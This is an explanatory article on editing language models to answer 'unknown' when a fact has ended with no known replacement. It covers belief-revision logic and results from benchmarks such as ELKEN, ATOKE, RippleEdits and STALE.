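# Editing a language model to answer "unknown" when a fact has changed and no replacement is given

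## What does it mean to edit a fact to "unknown"?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, answers factual questions mostly from what it learned in training. Some of its answers go out of date because the world changes after training ends. Knowledge editing techniques change what a model answers about chosen facts without retraining it, whether through its internal weights, its prompt or an attached memory. Usually the editor has a new answer to replace the old one. In an edit to "unknown", the editor knows only that the old answer no longer holds, and the edited model should answer "unknown".

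*Event-level Knowledge Editing* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates an edit to "unknown" with an invented event in which the footballer Lionel Messi, captain of the American club Inter Miami, leaves for Inter Milan. The edited model should answer that Messi's club is Inter Milan and that his league is Serie A, the top Italian division. If a user asks who captains Inter Miami, the expected answer is "Unknown". The announcement doesn't mention the captaincy, but Messi must have given it up, since nobody captains a club he has left, and nothing in the announcement implies who has it now. Peng and colleagues built a benchmark around events like this one, and to their knowledge nobody had explored edits to "unknown" before. None of the six earlier editing benchmarks in their comparison includes such edits.

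### How a model holds a fact, and why the old answer stays

During pre-training, a program runs a huge body of text through the model and gradually adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts each next word better. Nobody enters facts as records. In *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) point out that a neural model, unlike a conventional database, memorises facts implicitly, in parameters that nobody can easily read.

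Language models learn facts mainly through repetition. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers inserted fictional facts into the training text and tracked the probability that the model gave them. The model's knowledge of a fact built up through many tiny updates and decayed unless the fact kept appearing. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that in OLMo, an openly published model, the chance of correct recall rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of times a fact occurred in the training text.

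*The Future of Facts* (2026) summarizes research suggesting that a language model stores facts in its MLP layers, blocks that recur throughout the network and transform the signal at each word position separately. *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) emphasizes instead that facts and linguistic patterns are entangled across billions of parameters, which makes it hard to check or update any one of them. The two descriptions are compatible, since the MLP layers contain a great many parameters. Changing a fact is also difficult because, according to *The Future of Facts*, fine-tuning a model on "A is B" does not teach it "B is A". So the answers to "Who captains Inter Miami?" and "Which club does Messi captain?" may need to be edited separately, even though a person would regard them as one piece of knowledge.

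A language model's parameters do not change when a fact does, so a name that filled the training text for years remains a likely continuation after that person has left the job. A model can also give answers that were already out of date when its training data ended. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking two OLMo2 models about 18 recurring facts, such as the latest Winter Olympics host or the latest British prime minister, with three phrasings for each. The training data ran to about the end of 2023. Straight after pre-training, the models gave the answer current at that date for 4% of the prompts and a real but older answer for 81%. For the other 15% they named somebody or something that had never held the title, and they never declined to answer. Frequency would explain the lag, because older holders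 have had longer to accumulate mentions, but the experiment did not test this.

Models also give outdated answers confidently. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked six small models (two to nine billion parameters) about heads of government, coaches, chairs and owners. They measured entropy, which is low when a model puts most of its probability on one continuation and high when it spreads the probability over many. Entropy averaged 1.12 for correct answers about unchanged facts, 1.99 when the model named a past holder, and 2.93 when it made up a name. About 31% of the past-holder answers were more confident than the median correct answer. Elbadry and colleagues argue that the model is retrieving something it learned, so its confidence reflects the strength of the retrieval, not whether the fact still holds. Asking again does not help, because the model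 gives the same outdated name each time.

An assistant can give an outdated answer even when the same reply contains evidence that the fact has changed. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists asked commercial assistants "Who is the Pope?" in late May 2025. Pope Francis had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot each named Francis as the current pope in at least one reply, and Copilot's reply also included the date of his death. This evidence is anecdotal and concerns only the free products available that spring.

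### An edit with its last term missing

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object: (Inter Miami, captain, Messi). An ordinary edit keeps the first two terms and swaps the third. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQUAKE*, write it as

$$e = (s, r, o \rightarrow o^*)$$

and give as an example (United Kingdom, head of government, Boris Johnson → Rishi Sunak). The edit counts as a success, on the simplest test, if the model now completes "The Prime Minister of the United Kingdom is" with o\*. De Cao and colleagues had set up the task in much the same shape two years before: for a chosen input, the model should prefer an alternative prediction *a* to its old prediction *y*, and keep every other prediction as it was.

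Both definitions assume that the editor has an o\* to supply, and Zhong and colleagues' benchmark requires one. They drew invented replacements from the objects that go with each relation, and they made sure that every edited chain of facts still led to an answer. That is reasonable for testing whether a model carries a change through to its consequences, but it excludes every case in which the old object no longer holds and no new one is given.

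The gap is easier to see with dates attached. Elbadry and colleagues treat a fact as a function of time, with each holder correct from a start date to an end date. In an ordinary edit one interval closes and another opens. With an ended fact, the editor learns that an interval has closed and learns nothing about the next. (Elbadry and colleagues dropped all questions that fell between one holder and the next, so their results have no bearing on vacancies.)

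An edit to "unknown" can be written as (Inter Miami, captain, Messi → Unknown), and in practice an editor may do exactly that. But "Unknown" describes the state of the model's information rather than naming a captain, so it has different consequences for related questions. After an ordinary edit, a question about the captain's wife has a new answer, which depends on who the new captain is. This edit names no new captain, so the right answer to that question is also "unknown".

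Even with a real o\*, models handle the consequences of an edit badly. Zhong and colleagues edited GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, using ROME, a method that rewrites the weights of one layer. The edited model recalled 88.3% of the new facts but correctly answered only 7.4% of the questions that depended on them, compared with 40.5% of such questions before the edits. This matters for the Messi case because the lost captaincy is a consequence that the editor never spelled out.

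Real facts sometimes end without a replacement. The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which hears appeals in trade disputes, is supposed to have seven members. METI's *Issues Concerning the WTO Appellate Body*, a column from Japan's trade ministry, explains that a successor is normally selected before a member's term ends. From June 2017 the members' terms ended one after another, governments could not reach the consensus needed to replace them, and by December 2020 no members were left. Wu's *‘Painful’ exit of Chinese member leaves WTO appeals body without a judge* reported that the last to leave was Zhao Hong of China. The WTO's Director-General resigned early in the same year, and Lowy Institute's *The World Trade Organization* (2020) warned that a single WTO member could deadlock the choice of a replacement. The papacy was also vacant between Francis's death and Leo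 XIV's election.

These cases differ from Messi's because somebody who followed the Appellate Body closely in December 2020 could say more than "unknown", since the seats were known to be vacant. An editor who has heard only that Zhao Hong's term is over cannot tell whether the seat is empty or has been filled, so for that editor the answer is "unknown". Peng and colleagues also give examples in which the fact has a new value that the editor doesn't know. A footballer who changes clubs gets "Unknown" for his jersey number, although he will surely wear one, and a head of state who loses an election gets "Unknown" for the place where he now has his office.

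An ended fact was true but no longer is. A retracted claim, such as a finding from a scientific paper that the journal has withdrawn, has lost its support but may still be true.

### The goal in three parts

For questions about facts, the aim of an edit to unknown comes down to a rule with three branches. Let $f_\theta$ stand for the model before the edit and $f_{\theta_e}$ for the model after it. For a question $x$,

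$$f_{\theta_e}(x)=\begin{cases} o^* & \text{if the event supplies a new answer } o^* \\ \text{“unknown”} & \text{if the event ends the old answer and supplies no other} \\ f_\theta(x) & \text{if the event leaves the answer alone} \end{cases}$$

Peng and colleagues define the goal as two cases, the expected answer and the old output, and allow "Unknown" as an expected answer. Their definition also covers forecasts, such as the trend in Inter Milan's ticket revenue. Splitting the first case into new answers and "Unknown" is useful because a single average over both can hide failure on withdrawn answers behind success on new ones.

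Questions under the first two branches are in scope, and the model's reliability is the share of them it answers as the edit requires. The rest are out of scope. Some of these are closely related to the edit. Peng and colleagues built theirs from the people and clubs in the event, using relations that the event does not change, such as Messi's birthplace. The model's locality is the share of out-of-scope questions that it answers the same way before and after the edit. The answers don't have to be correct, so a model that was wrong about the birthplace before the edit should be wrong in the same way afterwards. De Cao and colleagues gave a practical reason for this. A company may have tested and analysed a model's predictions at length before using it, and an edit that changes unrelated predictions, even for the better, makes some of that testing invalid.

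The model can break the rule in three ways. It can give a stale answer by continuing to name Messi. It can invent a successor by naming some other plausible player. It can also guess the correct player, which still counts as a failure because the model had no grounds for the guess.

Models often invent names when asked about facts that have changed since training. All six models in Elbadry and colleagues' study gave a name that matched no past or present holder more often than they named a former holder. The counts were 864 against 355 for Llama-2, and nearly level at 135 against 127 for the larger of the two Gemma models. Nobody had told the models about the changes, so these counts show what they tend to produce by default, not how they respond to an edit.

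The remaining failure is abstention that spreads to other facts. The model correctly says "unknown" about Inter Miami's captain, but then also says it about the club's stadium, other clubs' captains, or where Messi plays now. In the extreme case, a model that answers "unknown" to everything gets every withdrawn fact right. Unedited models already differ widely in how often they refuse. The assistants in the EBU study refused 17 of 3,113 questions, while the fine-tuned versions of OLMo2 refused 54% of van Adrichem and colleagues' prompts, all of which had a correct answer at the end of the training data. Some of those refusals may have been wise, given how rarely the same models had been right before fine-tuning. But because a model can refuse this often without being edited, a bare "I don't know" is weak evidence that an edit has worked.

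### Neighbouring ideas

Abstention means saying that one does not know the answer or cannot determine it. A policy refusal can look much the same, but the assistant declines because its rules do not permit an answer, whatever information it has. For example, it may refuse to give out a private person's home address. If it refused in the same way to name Inter Miami's captain, it would mislead the user, who would reasonably conclude that it was withholding a name.

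Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if chosen data had never been in its training set. Peng and colleagues describe the edit to unknown as "a form of knowledge deletion or unlearning", and in both cases the model must stop giving an old answer. But the editor in the Messi case is adding the information that he has left. A model that had only lost its knowledge of who captained Inter Miami could still guess, and it might well guess Messi.

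## What should the model still say after a fact is withdrawn?

Suppose a club's captain is always one of three players, A, B or C, and a model believes it is A. The club then announces that A has given up the job. Either B or C could now be captain, so the model should answer "no" to "Is A the captain?" and "unknown" to "Who is the captain?".

Now suppose there was no announcement. The model's belief came from a newspaper article, which the newspaper has retracted because the reporter never checked the story. A may well still be captain. All three players remain possible, and "unknown" is the right answer to both questions. Answering "no" to "Is it A?" would assert something that no source has stated.

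Both sets of answers follow from the rule that the model should give an answer only if it is correct in every situation that is still possible. The rule also limits when the model should answer "unknown". If B and C are both Argentinian, a model told that A has stepped down can still answer that the captain is Argentinian. After the retraction, A might still be captain, so the model can give that answer only if A is Argentinian too.

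### Dropping a belief without adopting its opposite

Logicians have studied this kind of problem, called belief revision, since the 1980s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), the dominant theory is the AGM model, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. The model represents a reasoner's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, that includes everything those sentences logically imply. No real reasoner works out every implication, so the philosopher Isaac Levi suggested reading K as what the reasoner is committed to believing.

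Contraction by a sentence p, written K ÷ p, takes p out of the set and puts nothing in. Expansion, K + p, adds p and whatever now follows from it, and takes nothing out. Revision, K \* p, also adds p, but removes enough of the old beliefs to avoid a contradiction. Two identities, named after Levi and William Harper, connect these operations:

$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p \qquad \text{(Levi)}$$

$$K \div p = K \cap (K * \neg p) \qquad \text{(Harper)}$$

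Accepting p means first ceasing to believe not-p and then adding p. Ceasing to believe p means keeping only the old beliefs one would still hold after learning that p is false.

The model should respond to the newspaper's retraction with contraction, by dropping the claim that A is captain. *Declarative Representation of Revision Strategies* describes contraction as making a sentence underivable "without assuming its negation", and gives doubt about a source's reliability as one reason for doing it. After the club's announcement, the model must also accept that A is not captain. Under the Levi identity, it first drops the claim that A is captain, which leaves A, B and C as possible captains, and then adds that A is not captain, which leaves B and C.

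Contraction may leave some consequences of the withdrawn belief in place, because AGM gives high priority to keeping old beliefs. A reasoner who believed that the captain was A also believed that it wasn't C. Contraction must allow at least one situation in which A is not captain, but it need not allow all of them. If B is a much more plausible captain than C, the reasoner can give up the belief that A is captain and still rule out C. The toy case works as described only if B and C are about equally plausible.

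AGM contraction can also keep too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a reader who learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A knowledgeable friend then says the book is a historical novel, and the reader stops believing that Cleopatra had any children. Later a reliable source confirms that she did have a child. The reader should now believe only that she had a child. But AGM contraction obeys a postulate called recovery, $K \subseteq (K \div p) + p$, under which adding a sentence back restores everything that was removed with it, so the reader again believes in both the son and the daughter. Logicians have argued about recovery more than about any other postulate in the field. For retracted claims, the objection to recovery seems right, because confirming one detail of a discredited source is no reason to restore the others.

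### When the world has changed

AGM revision works best when the world stays the same and the reasoner learns more about it. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon argued in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992) that a changed world needs a separate operation, which they called update. Most changes to databases are updates. For example, when an employee gets a 5% raise, the database needs a new salary even though the old one was correct before the raise.

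The choice between revision and update makes no difference in the toy case. Creignou, Ktari and Papini (2024) point out in *Belief Erasure in Propositional Logic* that the two coincide when the reasoner starts with only one possibility in mind. They can differ when the reasoner was already unsure. Suppose the model knows only that the captain is A or B. If somebody corrects it by saying "it isn't A, and never was", it should conclude that the captain is B. Now suppose instead that A left the club this week. If A was captain, the job has gone to B or C, and if B was captain, he still is. The captain could therefore be B or C, so the model should say "unknown". An editor who treated A's departure as a correction would have the model name B without good reason.

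Update gets this right because it handles each possibility separately. Let ψ be a formula for the old beliefs, μ the new information, and Mod(·) the set of situations in which a formula is true. Then

$$\text{Mod}(\psi \diamond \mu) = \bigcup_{w \in \text{Mod}(\psi)} \min(\text{Mod}(\mu), \le_w)$$

where ≤<sub>w</sub> ranks situations by how close they are to w. Each situation w that the reasoner thought possible moves to the nearest situations in which μ is true, and the reasoner pools the results. Revision instead looks for the situations nearest to the old beliefs taken as a whole, which is why it jumps to B.

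Katsuno and Mendelzon also defined a changing-world counterpart to contraction, called erasure:

$$\psi \ominus \mu \equiv \psi \vee (\psi \diamond \neg\mu)$$

An ended fact A needs update by "not A", which in the toy case leaves only B and C possible. Erasure is too weak because it joins the old beliefs to the updated ones with an "or", so erasing A leaves A, B and C all possible. Descriptions of erasure can still make it sound like the right operation for an ended fact. *Compositional Belief Update* (2014) presents it as a way of removing out-of-date information, and Creignou and colleagues introduce it as dealing with beliefs that are no longer true.

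Erasure fits a fact that *may* have ended. For example, A's term as captain was due to finish in June, it is now July, and nobody has reported what happened. Creignou and colleagues give a similar example. A reasoner believes that exactly one of two objects is on a table, and a robot is sent to make sure that a particular one of them is not. Erasure leaves three possibilities: only the other object is there, the table is empty, or the robot's target is still on it. The last makes sense only if the robot might have failed.

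### Do these norms apply to language models?

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that model editing is belief revision and has the same unsolved problems. One of the twelve problems they list directly concerns withdrawn facts. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, he or she could live in several other places, and there is little reason to prefer any of them. Hase and colleagues expect the same difficulty with many claims of the form "It is not the case that X" where X used to be true, because a tester will struggle to decide what probability the model should give to each alternative.

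An edit to "unknown" avoids part of this difficulty, because a tester who marks "unknown" as correct has to know that more than one answer is still possible but doesn't have to know how likely each one is.

Another of the twelve problems is harder to avoid. A language model can express doubt through the probabilities it gives to different words or through the words themselves, and Hase and colleagues point out that an edit may change the wrong one. After A steps down, a model could put half its probability on "B" and half on "C". That is a reasonable state of belief, but a user who asks gets one name, with no sign that the other was just as likely. An edit to "unknown" therefore has to move the model's probability onto "unknown", not just lower its confidence in the old answer.

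Hase and colleagues also doubt whether language models have beliefs to revise, though they leave the question open. A model trained on the writing of many people may imitate different people in different contexts, so it is unclear whose belief an edit changes. Learning to predict words in a fixed body of text also gives a model no practice in revising beliefs, so there is little reason to expect a few extra training steps on one sentence to produce a rational revision. But developers train chatbots further to give truthful and consistent answers, and this training may give the chatbots something like beliefs of their own.

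Hase and colleagues trained a small model, with 83 million parameters, from scratch on simple sentences built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They made some facts depend on others, so that a person's place of education, for instance, made certain occupations more likely. They used a separate Bayesian calculation to find the probabilities an ideal reasoner would hold after each edit. The edited model always gave the new answer to the edited question, but when the edit should also have changed the answer to a dependent question, the model got that answer right only 1% of the time. The probabilities it gave to a statement and its negation also did not add up to one, either before or after editing.

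That last failure suggests trouble for facts that have ended, since "A is no longer captain" is a negation. It is weak evidence about large models, though. Hase and colleagues note that their model lacked the basic logical skills of larger ones, and all their edits supplied a new answer. I would use the norms to judge a model's answers, whether or not the model reached them by revising anything.

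### Questions about the past

When a captain steps down, it is still true that he used to be captain. The logic handles this by attaching times to sentences, an approach that the Stanford Encyclopedia credits to Katsuno and Mendelzon. A belief becomes a pair ⟨p, t⟩, meaning that p holds at time t. If he stepped down in June, the model keeps ⟨he is captain, May⟩ and adds ⟨he is not captain, June⟩. If the newspaper retracts its story that he was captain, the model drops the May belief as well. Designers can store dates like these in a memory attached to a model, but an ordinary edit to the weights has no obvious place for them.

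With a question about the past added, the toy case looks like this:

| Question | A has stepped down | The report about A has been retracted | A may have stepped down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it A now? | No | Unknown | Unknown |
| Who is it now? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Was it A before? | Yes | Unknown | Yes |

The answer to "Who is it now?" is the same in every column, so a tester who asks only this question cannot tell whether the model correctly represents what happened.

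Existing editing methods do very badly on the bottom row. In *History Matters*, Yin, Jiang and colleagues (2023) distinguish correcting a mistake from updating a fact that has changed, and argue that an update should leave the model's knowledge of the past intact. To test this, they built a benchmark called ATOKE from facts with start and end dates in YAGO, a database drawn largely from Wikipedia. They arranged the facts into chains, such as the successive presidents of the United States. They kept 8,820 chains for which GPT-J could name at least one holder, and treated the latest one it could name as its current belief. They then added an invented future holder to the end of each chain so there was always a newer one to teach.

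They then edited GPT-J to move along the chain and asked about both the new holder and the old one. Some questions gave dates ("Who was the President of the United States from 2009 to 2017?") and others used relative terms ("in the previous term"). The table below gives the percentage of correct answers after a single edit. MEND trains a second network to compute the weight changes, and MEMIT extends ROME to several layers.

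| Method | New holder, with dates | Old holder, with dates | Old holder, relative terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 80.47 | 1.73 | 0.68 |
| ROME | 99.99 | 2.41 | 1.56 |
| MEMIT | 99.66 | 2.22 | 1.21 |
| MEND with METO | 83.26 | 30.14 | 30.17 |
| ROME with METO | 99.95 | 20.25 | 16.29 |
| MEMIT with METO | 86.40 | 30.31 | 24.32 |

When Yin and colleagues used ROME to edit GPT-J, the model learned almost every new holder but lost nearly all the old ones, even though the editing sentences included dates. They attribute this to the editing methods, which raise the probability of the new answer and do nothing to protect the old one. Their partial remedy, METO, edits in the old and new facts together, each with its dates, and also trains the model to predict those dates. It helps a good deal, but the edited models still get at least two thirds of the questions about the past wrong, and MEMIT's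 score on the new holders drops by 13 points.

None of ATOKE's edits withdraws a fact without replacing it. One of its three datasets has a similar form, keeping the same holder and moving the end date later, as when a president remains in office for another year. Recording that a fact has ended would also keep the holder, but would add an end date where there was none. The ATOKE results don't show how well that would work. It might work well because no new name competes with the old one. But a model trained to answer "unknown" whenever a question mentions Inter Miami's captain may well answer "unknown" for 2024 too.

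### Facts that depended on the old one

Messi's transfer also ended his captaincy, and further facts depend on the captaincy in turn. The most detailed study of such knock-on effects is *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2024). Its benchmark, RippleEdits, checks an edit against six criteria, which the paper illustrates with an edit that gives the musician Prince an additional sibling. The right-hand column below, which is not part of RippleEdits, applies each criterion to a captain who leaves without a known successor.

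| Criterion | After Prince gains a sibling | After Messi leaves Inter Miami |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | The new sibling has Prince as a sibling | Messi no longer captains Inter Miami |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include the new sibling's | The captain's birthplace is unknown |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, include the new one | The captain of the club that David Beckham co-owns is unknown |
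| Subject aliasing | The edit also holds under Prince's full name | The edit also holds for "Inter Miami CF" |
| Preservation | Prince's other siblings remain | A co-captain, if there was one, remains |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same | The club's stadium is the same |

Cohen and colleagues tested 2,000 edits based on recent facts, 1,000 edits about random subjects, and 1,000 edits about popular subjects. They scored only edits that had worked, and only questions whose underlying facts the model knew before the edit. On LLaMA, a seven-billion-parameter model, ROME averaged 60.8% across the criteria for recent facts and just under 50% for each of the other two groups. Stating the new fact in the prompt instead scored between 81% and 83% on all three. Logical generalization was especially poor for popular subjects, which have many more connected facts to correct. ROME on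 GPT-J scored 5.5% on it for popular subjects, compared with 53.8% for random ones.

In the study, Cohen and colleagues read samples of 200 wrong answers. On LLaMA, 45% of the wrong answers after a ROME edit were abstentions such as "unknown" or "a mystery". When the new fact was put in the prompt instead, 71% were abstentions and only 11% repeated the old answer.

Cohen and colleagues were right to count those abstentions as errors, because every question in RippleEdits has an answer. Their definition of a ripple effect includes facts that the model should delete, but they wrote no questions to which "unknown" is the correct reply. After a withdrawal, many of the same abstentions would be right. But that wouldn't show that these models are good at withdrawals, because a model that abstains even when it could have worked out the answer may not be able to tell when an answer is available and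 when it isn't.

Whether a dependent fact should become unknown also depends on why the reasoner believed it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently. Bob expects Ms Smith to vote for the subsidy because he believes she will do so if and only if her party supports it. When they learn that the party will not support the subsidy, Abe still expects her to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to. Both have reasoned correctly, although they started with the same opinions about the party and Ms Smith.

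If Abe and Bob had heard only that the report about the party was unreliable, Abe would again keep his opinion of Ms Smith, but Bob would no longer have one. Retracting a claim should therefore also remove the conclusions that rested on it alone and leave those with other support. A software agent should treat its notes the same way when one of them comes into doubt. A language model's weights contain no readable record of which facts support which, so an editor usually has to decide from outside the model which conclusions to remove.

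### When the successor is obvious

Peng and colleagues expect a model "without additional information" to answer "Unknown" when asked who Inter Miami's captain is. Sometimes a model has additional information from its training. If a president of the United States resigns, for example, the vice-president immediately becomes president by law. A model that has learned this rule and the vice-president's name should answer with that name, even if the editor entered only the resignation.

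In the toy case, a rule that the vice-captain, B, takes over would eliminate C and leave only B. Weaker background knowledge would only make B more plausible than C, so reasonable people could differ. Hase and colleagues point out that two reasoners with different background beliefs can rationally draw different conclusions from the same evidence. They knew of no earlier work on model editing that had checked a model's background beliefs before judging its answers. Without this check, a tester cannot be sure whether a model that answers "B" is guessing or applying a rule.

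I think the model can fairly name a default successor only when a rule fills the post automatically and covers the event that vacated it. The vice-president takes over when a president resigns, but not when a president loses an election. A football club's vice-captain may captain the next match, but the club or the coach still has to choose a new captain, so "unknown" is still the better answer, perhaps with a mention of who is likely to stand in. The WTO's Appellate Body had no deputies to take over, and its seats stayed empty.

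Even a sound rule can produce a stale answer, because the model's information about who the deputy is may be out of date. When van Adrichem and colleagues asked models for the current holder of a post, the models usually named a former one. A careful answer would therefore give the rule along with the name, such as "The president has resigned and the vice-president takes over by law. According to my latest information, the vice-president is X." Anyone who builds a test of withdrawals needs to record which posts have such a rule, or the test will count this answer as an invented successor.

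## Do models answer "unknown" when told that a fact has changed?

Models often answer "unknown", but less reliably than they give a new answer when the change supplies one. The most direct evidence comes from ELKEN, Peng and colleagues' benchmark built around events like Messi's transfer. When the prompt described the event, GPT-4 answered "unknown" to 63.6% of the questions that called for it, compared with 79.9% correct on questions where the event led to a specific new answer.

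### How ELKEN works

Peng and colleagues started from 16 types of event that tend to change facts, such as resignations, marriages and transfers. For each type they wrote a template, for example "[Player A] transferred to [Club B]". Three of the researchers went through 81 common relations from Wikidata and listed the facts that each type of event definitely changes. In their list for a transfer, the player's club, league, coach, and city and country of residence take new values, and his jersey number becomes "Unknown".

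The researchers filled the templates with frequently mentioned people and organisations, removed absurd results such as the transfer of a dead footballer, and had GPT-3.5 rewrite each event as a short news item. This produced 841 factual events. The test portion has 797 questions whose right answer is "unknown", 1,374 with a specific answer, and 1,982 whose answers the event should not change. Elections are in the training portion, so the question about the defeated head of state's office is not among the 797.

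The main comparison used the simplest kind of edit, which was to state the event in the prompt. Each prompt also contained a question and an instruction to assume that the event had happened. Peng and colleagues told the model to reply "unknown" if it did not know the answer, and otherwise to give only a noun. The table gives each model's percentage of correct answers and its locality, which here compares the model's answers with and without the event in the prompt.

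| Model | Right answer is "unknown" | Right answer is specific | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 28.2 | 63.9 | 29.1 |
| TULU 2 | 44.2 | 76.5 | 53.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 50.1 | 73.8 | 39.8 |
| Gemini Pro | 54.0 | 73.2 | 41.6 |
| GPT-4 | 63.6 | 79.9 | 56.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.8 | 60.0 | 32.7 |

Five of the six models did worse on withdrawn facts than on replaced ones. The gap was widest for GPT-J, the only one not trained to follow instructions. Peng and colleagues take this as a sign that such training helps a model drop old facts. GPT-J is also the oldest of the six, so other improvements in the newer models could also explain the result.

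GPT-3.5 had the best score on withdrawn facts and the worst on replaced ones, which suggests that it answered "unknown" too readily. Its results on questions that need background knowledge also suggest this. For instance, working out which league Messi now plays in requires knowing that Inter Milan is in Serie A. GPT-3.5 answered only 23.3% of these questions correctly, although it could recall 82.2% of the background facts. GPT-4 answered 62.0% correctly.

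Peng and colleagues attribute these errors to the models' failure to recognize how far an event's effects reach. Frequent abstention would also lower the scores, and it was a common cause of error when Cohen and colleagues put new facts in the prompt. The accuracy figures do not separate abstentions from other wrong answers, so they cannot show whether abstention caused these errors. They also do not show whether GPT-4 repeated the old answer or made up a new one for the 36% of withdrawn facts it got wrong.

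### Answers that should have stayed the same

GPT-4's locality of 56.9%, the best result of the six, means that its answers to about 850 of the 1,982 unrelated questions changed when the prompt included the event. Some of these changes may be harmless. Peng and colleagues compared answers by exact match, so a model that said "Rosario" without the event and "Rosario, Argentina" with it would count as having changed its answer about Messi's birthplace. Other changes could be serious faults, where the model began to answer "unknown" about facts that the event did not affect, but the locality score does not distinguish these from the harmless ones.

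The test also made locality harder to maintain because the event appeared before every unrelated question. A real system would try to include the event only when it was relevant. Peng and colleagues tested one such system, SERAC, which stores edits in an external memory and uses a trained classifier to predict whether a question needs one. With SERAC, GPT-4's locality rose to 80.6%, but its accuracy on in-scope questions fell from 73.5% to 31.4%. The classifier was right only 69.1% of the time, so it probably left the event out of many questions that depended on it.

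Fine-tuning models on the text of the events worked far worse. Peng and colleagues tried this with the three open models (GPT-J, TULU 2 and Mistral 7B), and no model answered more than 4.7% of the in-scope factual questions correctly. Even if all of those correct answers had been "unknown", the best model would have answered "unknown" for only about 13% of the withdrawn facts.

ELKEN's scores have other weaknesses as a measure of edits to unknown. Exact-match scoring rejects "not yet announced", which would be at least as useful to a user as "unknown". Parts of the answer key are also debatable. For example, it lists a transferred player's new home as his new club's city, but a careful reader might object that nobody has reported where he will live. The events are all invented and contradict what the models learned in training, so a model might answer "unknown" because it treats the story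 as unreliable. Finally, Peng and colleagues ran the commercial models between December 2023 and February 2024, and their open models had only six or seven billion parameters, so the scores are weak evidence of how often current models would fail.

### Remarks that end a fact without saying so

ELKEN gives the model the relevant event directly. An assistant that remembers past conversations has a harder task, because people rarely say when something they said earlier is no longer true. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says he cycles to work every day and, months later, mentions that he broke his leg playing basketball. The assistant should stop suggesting bike routes, even though he does not mention cycling the second time.

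Their benchmark contains 400 pairs of remarks like these. Language models wrote the pairs, and the researchers checked and edited them. Each pair appears in a history of about 150,000 tokens (words or parts of words), made up of 50 chat sessions, 48 of which are about unrelated things.

In half of the pairs (200), both remarks concern the same attribute of the user, which Chao and colleagues call a co-referential conflict. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities in a new apartment in Portland. The later remark always supplies a new value, so these cases are ordinary replacements.

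In the other half, a change in one attribute undermines a belief about another, as the broken leg does with the cycling. Chao and colleagues call this a propagated conflict. Their instructions for writing these 200 pairs ruled out any mention of the affected attribute or its new value, so any case without a replacement must be among them. In some of these pairs, though, the assistant can infer the replacement. For example, one user keeps two evenings a week free for friends, then starts a night-shift rotation that leaves one free evening, so the assistant can work out the new limit. The broken leg, however, rules out the bicycle but doesn't show whether the user now takes a taxi, gets a lift or works from home. The published scores do not separate these two kinds of case.

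Chao and colleagues asked three questions about each pair:

- A direct question asks whether the old belief still holds, for example "does the user still commute to the office by bike?"
- A question with a false premise treats the old belief as current, for example by asking for a new scenic cycling route to work.
- An ordinary request mentions neither remark but depends on the change, such as asking for the best way to get to the office tomorrow.

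The table shows the percentage of replies that passed. LightMem stores and retrieves memories for a language model, in this case GPT-4o-mini. The other rows are for models that read the history directly.

| System | Direct: same attribute | Direct: propagated | False premise: same attribute | False premise: propagated | Request: same attribute | Request: propagated | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
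| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0 | 69.0 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 71.0 | 55.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0 | 42.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 39.0 | 23.0 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41.0 | 25.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 42.0 | 23.5 | 22.4 |
| LightMem | 52.5 | 21.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 23.5 | 7.5 | 17.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 29.0 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 1.5 | 8.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.5 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 2.6 |

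Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest in May 2026, at 55.2% overall. It identified most changes when asked about them directly, but usually answered as if the old belief were still true when the question assumed it. The other models almost never rejected a false premise. After a fact is withdrawn, a model may therefore correctly answer "no" to "Is Messi still the captain?" but still help a user write a letter to "Inter Miami's captain, Lionel Messi".

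Nearly every system scored lower on the propagated conflicts, which are the only cases that can lack a replacement. But another likely cause of the lower scores is that the model has to work out that the old belief is affected, whether or not it can find a new value.

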